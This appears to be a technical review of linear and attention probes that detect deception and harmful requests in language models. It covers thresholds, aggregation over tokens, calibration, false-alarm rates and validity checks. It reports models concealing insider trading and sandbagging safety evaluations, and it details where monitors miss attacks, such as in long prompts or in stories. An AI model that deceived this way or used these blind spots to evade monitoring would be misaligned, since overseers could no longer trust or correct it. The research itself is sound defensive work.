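The maximum ranks the honest answer above all the deceptive ones because of one stray token. The mean ranks the short answers correctly but puts the long deceptive one below the honest one. Attention helps, but 990 irrelevant tokens with small weights still dilute the lie's score. The rolling mean does best here only because the lie is exactly as long as the window. If the lie were two tokens long, the rolling mean would be 0.8, barely above the honest answer's 0.6.

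Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used a related rule, the exponential moving average, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the highest average becomes the score for the text. If the average starts at 0, a single token scoring 6 raises it only to 3, while ten in a row scoring 4 raise it to almost 4. The researchers fitted the probe on average activations and applied the moving average only when using it, so that it would miss less in long prompts.

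### When the monitor can stop an answer

The rule matters even more if the monitor can interrupt the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes language-model classifiers that check answers as users receive them, and points out that a decision to stop can't be retracted. One score above the threshold is therefore enough to stop the answer, however low the later scores are, so the classifiers' training partly used the highest probability reached so far.

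Averaging the scores doesn't avoid the problem if the monitor checks the running mean after every token. After one token, the running mean is that token's score, so a stray high score at the start can end a harmless answer. The threshold has to allow for the highest value the running mean reaches, not only its final value.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained linear probes to detect harmful content as a model writes. During training, they averaged each probe's scores over a sliding window so that one unusually high activation couldn't flag a whole conversation. Each label applied to a whole exchange between user and model, so a simple training method would push the probe to flag the opening of a harmful answer even if the opening itself was harmless. They therefore gave more weight to the tokens that mattered most for the classification, so that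 the probe could leave a harmless opening unflagged.

Their final system screened everything with a probe, then used a probe combined with a separate classifier to check what the first probe flagged. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. This rate is per exchange, so it already includes the effect of checking many tokens.

### What long texts do to each rule

The clearest comparison of these rules comes from Kramár and colleagues, who tested probes for cyberattack requests on prompts of very different lengths. They fitted most of the probes on short texts and chose each threshold on separate validation data, which also contained no long prompts. False alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The table shows error rates for five of the probes:

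| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fitted with attention, used with maxima | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention within a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

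All five probes look similar on short prompts, so testing only on short prompts would not show a developer how the probes behave on long ones. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A 30-token request in a text that long makes up about 0.003% of the mean, so a probe that averages over tokens can miss it. The probe that uses maxima is more prone to false alarms on long texts, because each extra token is another chance of one.

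The rolling window largely solved both problems without any long training texts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks and falsely flagging 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

Different rules did better when the prompts changed in other ways. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while the exponential moving average missed 5%. But the moving average flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. When Gemini 2.5 Pro hid attacks inside stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them. Each probe kept the same threshold throughout, so these figures don't show how many of the errors a new threshold could have prevented.

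McKenzie and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking with probes for high-stakes conversations. Attention-weighted and mean probes were among the best, while maxima and rolling means worked well mainly on one set of medical dialogues. A probe that read only the last token was consistently poor. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a cyberattack request can be one sentence in a large file. A lie could be confined to one sentence or spread across a conversation, so the rule for combining token scores has to suit the kind of deception a developer expects.

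Single words could mislead the paper's attention probe. It classified a question about taking a food delivery out through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" changed the classification. In another text, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

### An early threshold that did not transfer

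The need for a separate threshold on generated text was already apparent in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fitted small neural networks to activations at the end of 6,084 true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They tested the networks on 245 sentences that the model, OPT-6.7b, had generated. People fact-checked these sentences and judged 48.6% of them true.

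With the usual threshold of 0.5, the networks classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell set aside 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which came out between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on the layer, and tested it on the rest:

| Layer | Supplied statements on new topics | Generated sentences, threshold 0.5 | Generated sentences, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71.0% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
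| 28 | 65.1% | 63.6% | 71.3% |

The new threshold recovered about half of the lost accuracy at layer 20, the best layer for supplied statements. The rest of the loss must have other causes, such as poorer ranking or vagueness in some generated sentences. For example, people labelled "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, although it is true in winter. The percentages are rough because the last column covers only about 170 sentences.

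The shift also appeared in a classifier that used text representations from a different model, BERT, which did better with a higher threshold but reached only 57% accuracy. This suggests that the generated sentences resembled the true calibration statements in style or wording. The researchers suspected that the networks classified anything plausible as true.

### A threshold that did transfer

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had much more success in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They compared two calibration sets for Llama 3.3 70B. One placed scientific facts after contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other used responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

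"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" tests probes in more realistic settings where Llama behaves deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets, which means the probe scored the deceptive response higher in at least 96% of pairs of one deceptive and one honest response, even though these settings were very unlike the calibration texts.

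The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception. At this threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The threshold may have worked partly because it didn't rely on the assumption that a midpoint between the two calibration classes would still be suitable for other text.

A false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary chat doesn't guarantee the same rate on honest answers in difficult situations. Suppose honest and deceptive scores in a test set follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.96. A threshold that catches 95% of the deceptive answers would then also flag about 20% of the honest ones. Flagging only 1% while still catching 95% would require an AUROC of about 0.998. Real scores needn't follow bell curves, but this rough calculation suggests that honest answers on topics such as insider trading could cause many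 more false alarms than ordinary chat.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high if deception is rare. If 100 out of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and falsely flag about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider probes promising but not yet a robust defence. Their instruction-based probe later failed when honest and deceptive answers both followed a persona prompt, which supports that caution.

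### Counting turns and counting conversations

A false-positive rate can also look lower than it is because of what the researchers count. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, such as returning an order, and then report to the user. They replayed transcripts written by Gemini models through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted probes on its activations. They used the highest token score in each transcript as the transcript's score.

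Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. They set false-positive rates per neutral turn and counted detections per deceptive transcript. The last column below shows how many harmless transcripts the probe would flag, calculated by assuming that each has 16 neutral turns, the benchmark's average length, and that false alarms are independent.

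| False positives per turn | Deceptive transcripts caught | Harmless transcripts flagged, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

False alarms probably cluster in some transcripts, so the true figures in the last column are likely to be lower. But the first row shows that comparing rates for different units can be misleading. Catching 18.9% of deceptive transcripts at a false-positive rate of 1% sounds weak but useful, yet a flag would mean very little if the probe also flagged 15% of harmless transcripts. The test set had only 37 deceptive transcripts of this kind, so 18.9% is seven of them.

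Ordinary AUROC makes such weaknesses hard to see because it covers all false-positive rates, including many that no developer would accept. In their work on prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead measured the area under the curve for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%.

### Reading a score as a probability

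Some probes turn their scores into probabilities. McKenzie and colleagues checked these probabilities by grouping texts with similar scores and comparing each group's average probability with the share that GPT-4o had labelled high-stakes. The share was higher in most groups, so the probes tended to underestimate how likely a text was to be high-stakes. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss some conversations that were more likely than not to be high-stakes.

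The errors varied between datasets, so a single correction for all of them would not have worked well. Probabilities were especially unreliable for posts about mental health, where the probes also ranked texts poorly, and for a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test examples.

The probability that a text with a given score is high-stakes also depends on how common high-stakes texts are. Each test set contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. Suppose half of the texts with a certain score in such a set are high-stakes. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes and nothing else changes, only 1% of conversations with that score will be high-stakes. A probe could therefore greatly overestimate this probability in use, even if it underestimated it on a balanced test set.

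A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used can help. McKenzie and colleagues first fitted probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts, then trained them further on a few texts from each evaluation dataset. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B at classifying the same kinds of text.

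Since AUROC rose, the extra examples must have improved the direction or the token weights. The synthetic texts remained useful even with 256 real examples. Fitting the probe on the synthetic texts first and then on the real examples worked slightly better than combining both from the start. The real examples were existing texts, not answers the probed model had written, so the experiment doesn't show that 32 generated answers would be enough for a deception probe.

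### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can leave some decisions to a language model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The system treated prompts that scored below the lower threshold as harmless and those that scored above the higher one as attacks, and a language model classified the rest. When the probe passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true order could be different.

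The combination can beat the stronger classifier because the two make different mistakes. A high false-positive rate is also more acceptable at the first stage, where a false alarm uses some computation but doesn't interrupt a user. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could flag 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations. However, a deceptive answer never reaches the language model if the probe confidently scores it as harmless.

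An offset in the probe's scores can keep deceptive answers from reaching the language model. Suppose harmless answers score about −2 and deceptive ones about 2 on the calibration texts, and the system passes anything between −1 and 1 to the language model. If every score is 4 lower on generated text, deceptive answers score about −2, and the system passes on almost none of them.

A constant offset doesn't affect the method McKenzie and colleagues used, because the method sends the language model a fixed share of cases around the median score, wherever that is. This suited their tests, where half of the texts were high-stakes and the median probably lay between the classes. If only 1% of answers are deceptive, a typical harmless answer has the median score, and the language model would mostly check answers that don't need it. The researchers don't recommend the method for real deployments.

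With fixed thresholds, a developer can at least watch what share of answers the probe passes on, which requires no labelled answers. If the share suddenly falls from 8% to 0.1%, or rises to 50%, the scores have probably shifted.

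## Checking that a probe is valid in both settings

Watching the share of answers a probe passes on can't show whether the probe ever measured deception. Six checks help with that question. Each catches some errors and misses others:

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test on calibration texts left out of the fitting | the probe fits quirks of individual texts | a confound that goes with the label in every text |
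| Compare with random directions | the classes differ so much that many directions separate them | a confound that lies along the fitted direction |
| Refit on random labels (a control task) | the probe is flexible enough to fit any labels | a confound that goes with the real labels |
| Compare with a classifier that sees only the text | the wording gives the label away | a confound that word counts don't capture, such as the role the model is playing |
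| Test on honest models and harmless texts | the probe flags things that aren't deceptive | the probe fails to flag deception too |
| Compare scores with the calibration range | an offset has moved scores far outside the range | the direction no longer separates the classes, but scores stay in range |

### Held-out texts, random directions and control tasks

High accuracy on held-out calibration texts shows only that the two calibration classes differ in some way that the activations reflect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how early truth probes failed on negated statements. A probe that had learned to recognise familiar word pairings could fail this way, because "Paris" and "France" appear together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

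*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar problem with probes fitted on honest and deceptive instructions. In one control, the responses stated no answer, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still separated the two instructions, which shows that a probe can recognise an instruction to deceive without detecting a lie.

Testing random directions shows how easy the classes are to separate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* drew ten random directions per layer in six models, and their AUROC stayed close to 0.5 everywhere. The scores were also tightly bunched, which is more informative than their average. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either, so the average is about 0.5 even when the classes are easy to separate. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

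*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measures a probe's advantage over random directions in standard deviations of the random directions' AUROC. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 is five standard deviations above chance if that standard deviation is 0.03, but only one above if it is 0.15.

Control tasks come from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a typical control task for grammar, the researcher gives each distinct word a random part of speech and trains a probe to predict it. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

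selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. For identifying parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Random labels don't always isolate what the probe has learned. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Yet another test in the paper suggested that this method was the most selective. A probe can learn the random labels because each word always gets the same one, and activations usually encode which word is present.

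For a difference in means, the equivalent check is to shuffle the calibration labels, recalculate the direction and test it on the same new texts. This needs more than a handful of calibration texts. Haralambiev fitted the end-of-prompt probe on four, which can be labelled as two honest and two deceptive in only six ways. Even if the labels were meaningless, the correct labelling would give the best result one time in six.

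Position needs its own control when a probe reads generated text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's reasoning would still lead to the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The study used two controls:

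- Every activation from the same position gets the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position.
- The real labels are shuffled among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link with the label.

The real probes beat the shuffled version in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must have used something besides position. A deception probe needs the same control if lies tend to come late in an answer.

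### Comparing a probe with the words alone

A probe may add nothing to what a simple classifier could learn from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the text-only score the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The probe's share of the space between them is

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that scores 0.8 has a share of one half if the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, but a share of zero if the floor is 0.8.

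Garg applied this to published probes, setting the ceiling to 1 where it was unknown. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that counted short sequences in the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the result does not establish whether the model represents them.

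Truth probes did better, but only on new kinds of statement. A classifier that used only the text reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on statements about which number was larger or smaller. When Garg trained the text classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Comparing a probe with a text classifier is therefore much more informative when the test texts differ from the calibration texts.

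Word counts are also a weak baseline, because a language model that reads the conversation can detect contradictions and implausible claims. In a lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, methods without access to activations performed much better than the organisers expected.

### Moving a probe to a later model

Tsatsos used several of these checks when moving probes for harmful requests from four base models to later ones. Each base model had two successors, one trained on another model's reasoning (distillation) and one trained to follow instructions.

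The main test set, XSTest, is difficult for a text classifier because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos left out each group of related prompts in turn, so each probe was tested on types of prompt that were not used to fit it. Tsatsos did not use the second set, OR-Bench, to fit any probe.

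| Test set | Text-only AUROC | Probe AUROC, base models | Change on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| OR-Bench | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 | −0.015 to +0.053 |

Ranking held up well when the model changed. But the probes' advantage over the text ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and from 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage on OR-Bench was small enough that it could be due to chance.

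The angle between the old and new directions predicted transfer poorly. The four largest rotations (30° to 35°) came with AUROC changes of −0.011 to +0.010 on XSTest, and the two smallest (about 17°) with changes of +0.027 and +0.006. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". These directions rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

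Thresholds were much less reliable. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A developer would need to reset the threshold for each new kind of text, and probably for each new model.

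Every reading in this study came from a prompt, so the results don't show that the probes would work on the model's answers. They do suggest testing transfer directly instead of inferring it from the angle between two directions.

### Why catching a liar doesn't validate a probe

Haralambiev argues that the probes are valid because they catch the Liar. This measures sensitivity (the share of deceptive cases that a probe flags) on one kind of case, but not specificity (the share of honest cases that it doesn't flag).

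In the Gemma results after each model's own text, the probe flagged the Liar 48.5% of the time and the unmodified model 88.2% of the time. If someone picks one of the two models at random and the probe flags it, the chance that it is the Liar is 48.5 / (48.5 + 88.2), or about 35%, down from 50% before the flag.

Good specificity on one honest model would not establish what the score measures. A probe that perfectly separated the Liar from a helpful model might be detecting hostility rather than deception. The comparison should include an openly hostile model that deceives nobody, and an honest model that writes a thought before answering.

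Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on the two probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They used false or misleading lines in settings where the model wasn't trying to fool anyone, and counted every flag as an error. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the texts that involved sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers, or an actor reciting a line. The probes flagged less than 36% of the texts in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie, or played a confused alien. The probe fitted on role-play flagged 96% of the answers from a medieval peasant character with mistaken beliefs, while the one fitted on instructions flagged 4%.

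These tests are hard to pass, and a developer might want to flag some of the false statements anyway. But a probe that flags them is detecting falsehood or a suspicious setting, and it should be named accordingly.

Comparing scores with the calibration range can reveal problems even without labels. The Fanatic's very high scores on Mistral were one such warning, and its average reached 31.45 in one layer of Gemma. The right reference is the spread of scores on held-out calibration texts, because individual texts can score well outside 0 to 1 without any offset. Scores far beyond that spread mean that the threshold is being applied to activations unlike those used to set it. The ranking may still be good, so the next step is to calculate AUROC on labelled answers.

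Scores within the range are not proof of validity either. A probe may simply never cross its threshold, as Fomin and colleagues found.

### What four test prompts can show

Haralambiev's detection rates suggest about four prompts per test. If a probe catches four out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 40% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate at which four successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

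*p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.40

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

Four prompts can still reveal a large difference between models. If a probe flags one model on all four and another on none, the split is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is only one of the 70 ways to distribute four flags over eight tests. This is decent evidence that the models differ on such prompts, but four prompts are too few to estimate precisely how often the probe flags either model.

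Reading four prompts at 16 layers doesn't give 64 independent tests, because one unusual prompt can affect the readings at every layer. Ten answers sampled from one prompt aren't independent tests either, because an unusual prompt can affect all ten.

Showing that false alarms are rare takes far more data. A developer would need about 370 independent harmless answers without a single false alarm to put the upper end of the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate below 1%. AUROC is also uncertain in small samples. A measured value of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.20 with ten texts per class and ±0.06 with 100.

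### A crossed design

A crossed design varies position, author and format separately, instead of changing several at once.

The experiment could work like this:

1. Choose matched prompts on which the model almost always lies or almost always tells the truth, and label its answers without using the probe.
2. For each answer, prepare a supplied version that makes the same claim at about the same length.
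3. Read activations at the end of the prompt, at a fixed marker in the model's own answer, and at the same marker in the supplied answer.
4. Score all of these with two probes, one calibrated with a neutral preamble and one without.
5. Record the activations for the model's own answer both during generation and in an exact-token replay.
6. For each combination, report AUROC, the average score of each class and the detection rates at a fixed threshold. Also fit a new probe on part of the data and test it on the rest.

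This gives six combinations, because the author of an answer can't affect the end of the prompt before it. The second probe adds almost no compute, since it scores the same activations as the first.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores during generation and replay differ by more than rounding | a mistake in indexing, templates or tokens, or a difference in software or settings |
| AUROC is high at the end of the prompt but low in both kinds of answer, while new probes work there | reading position |
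| AUROC is high in supplied answers but low in the model's own | wording that goes with authorship |
| AUROC stays high, but both class averages move | an offset, so the threshold needs resetting |
| The preamble improves detection rates but not AUROC | a format offset that the preamble corrects |
| The preamble changes AUROC | a change in the direction, which an irrelevant preamble of equal length can help explain |
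| New probes also fail | wrong labels, too little data, or no linear signal at that position |

If the preamble raises AUROC only in the model's own answers, format and authorship interact, and changing only one of them would not reveal the interaction.

Haralambiev's test of the Fanatic covers only two of the six combinations with the same calibration set. These are the Fanatic's own text and supplied text, both with the neutral thought, so the test can't isolate the effect of position or of the preamble.

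A lower score on generated text may also mean that the text contains less information. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies, where the best possible score was known. After a change in the data, the probe's score (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose slightly, so the probe went from 78% to 82% of the way between the floor and the best possible score. The model still represented about the same share of the available information.

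### Declaring where the prompts come from

All these results depend on which texts the researcher chose. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes stating that choice in advance. The researcher lists the features that can vary around the target, such as length, names and surrounding text, along with how often each value occurs in a reference collection. A program then draws prompts at those rates and logs every draw.

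Wilam used this to find which neurons in a small code model respond to elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. There are three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the target in its real role, such as a working `for` loop.
- Set B contains the same word in another role, such as "for" in a comment, with similar code around it.
- Set C contains ordinary code, which shows how much each neuron normally varies.

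A neuron's reading is its average response to set A minus its average response to set B, in units of its normal variation. Wilam generated both sets twice, with the same core structures but different surroundings, to measure how much the reading changes by chance. Two of the nine checks that follow must pass before anyone uses the readings. The real difference between A and B must be larger than the difference after shuffling their labels, and larger than the difference between two halves of the same set.

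Both passed easily on the 31 Python elements tested, but the other checks found problems. Changing the mix of prompts moved the typical reading 2.34 times as much as generating the prompts again did. The attempt to match the surrounding code in A and B also failed for all eight elements where Wilam checked it. Declaring a distribution lets others see and test how the result depends on it, but doesn't remove that dependence.

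The study also shows that high probe accuracy can be uninformative. Linear probes separated A from B with a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first training checkpoint and 0.999 at the last, so accuracy was hardly any use for telling stages of training apart.

Wilam didn't study deception, but the design would suit it. Set A could contain lies, set B the same words recited by an actor or translated, and set C ordinary answers. Drawing each set from both prompts and generated text would show whether the contrast between A and B holds in both settings.

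### Adding and removing the direction

A probe can detect a behaviour without reading anything the model uses to produce it. Two interventions test for a causal role. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation *h*, and removal subtracts whatever part of *h* lies along it:

steering: *h* + *αw*

removal: *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

If steering changes the behaviour, the direction can influence the output. If removing the direction reduces the behaviour, the model was relying on something along it. Steering can change the behaviour even when removal doesn't reduce it. Suppose a model lies when the first number in its activation is high, while the second number only reflects formality. The deceptive calibration texts were also more formal, so the fitted direction is (1, 3). Adding enough of this direction raises the first number and makes the model lie. But removing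 it from the activation (4, 0) gives (3.6, −1.2), and the model still lies because the first number is still high.

In experiments on refusal and sycophancy in a few open models, researchers found directions that could detect and steer a behaviour, but removing them didn't reduce it. Two behaviours are too few to show how common this is. If removing a direction doesn't reduce the behaviour, that also doesn't prove the direction played no part, because later layers may rebuild the missing signal or the model may store it in a nonlinear form.

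Both interventions need controls. Almost any large change to the activations can alter what a model writes, so *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also steered with random directions and compared how often fabricated answers became honest. The outcome measured should be the model's behaviour, not the probe's score, because steering can shift the score directly.

A null result means little if the measure of behaviour is insensitive. Before interpreting failed attempts to steer empathy, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) checked that its scoring tools could distinguish responses to emotional prompts from responses to neutral ones. It added a finer test with pairs of responses matched for warmth, because a tool can pass the first test and still miss the smaller changes that steering causes.

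Gupta and colleagues cite a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues as a good example of causal evidence. Removing one direction made several models stop refusing harmful requests but left their general abilities close to normal, which supports a claim about why the models refuse.

A probe used only for detection doesn't have to pass either causal test, because its direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. It does need a low error rate on the text it will monitor, including honest answers that look suspicious. The causal tests are necessary when a developer wants to use the direction to change the behaviour, or claims that the direction explains it.
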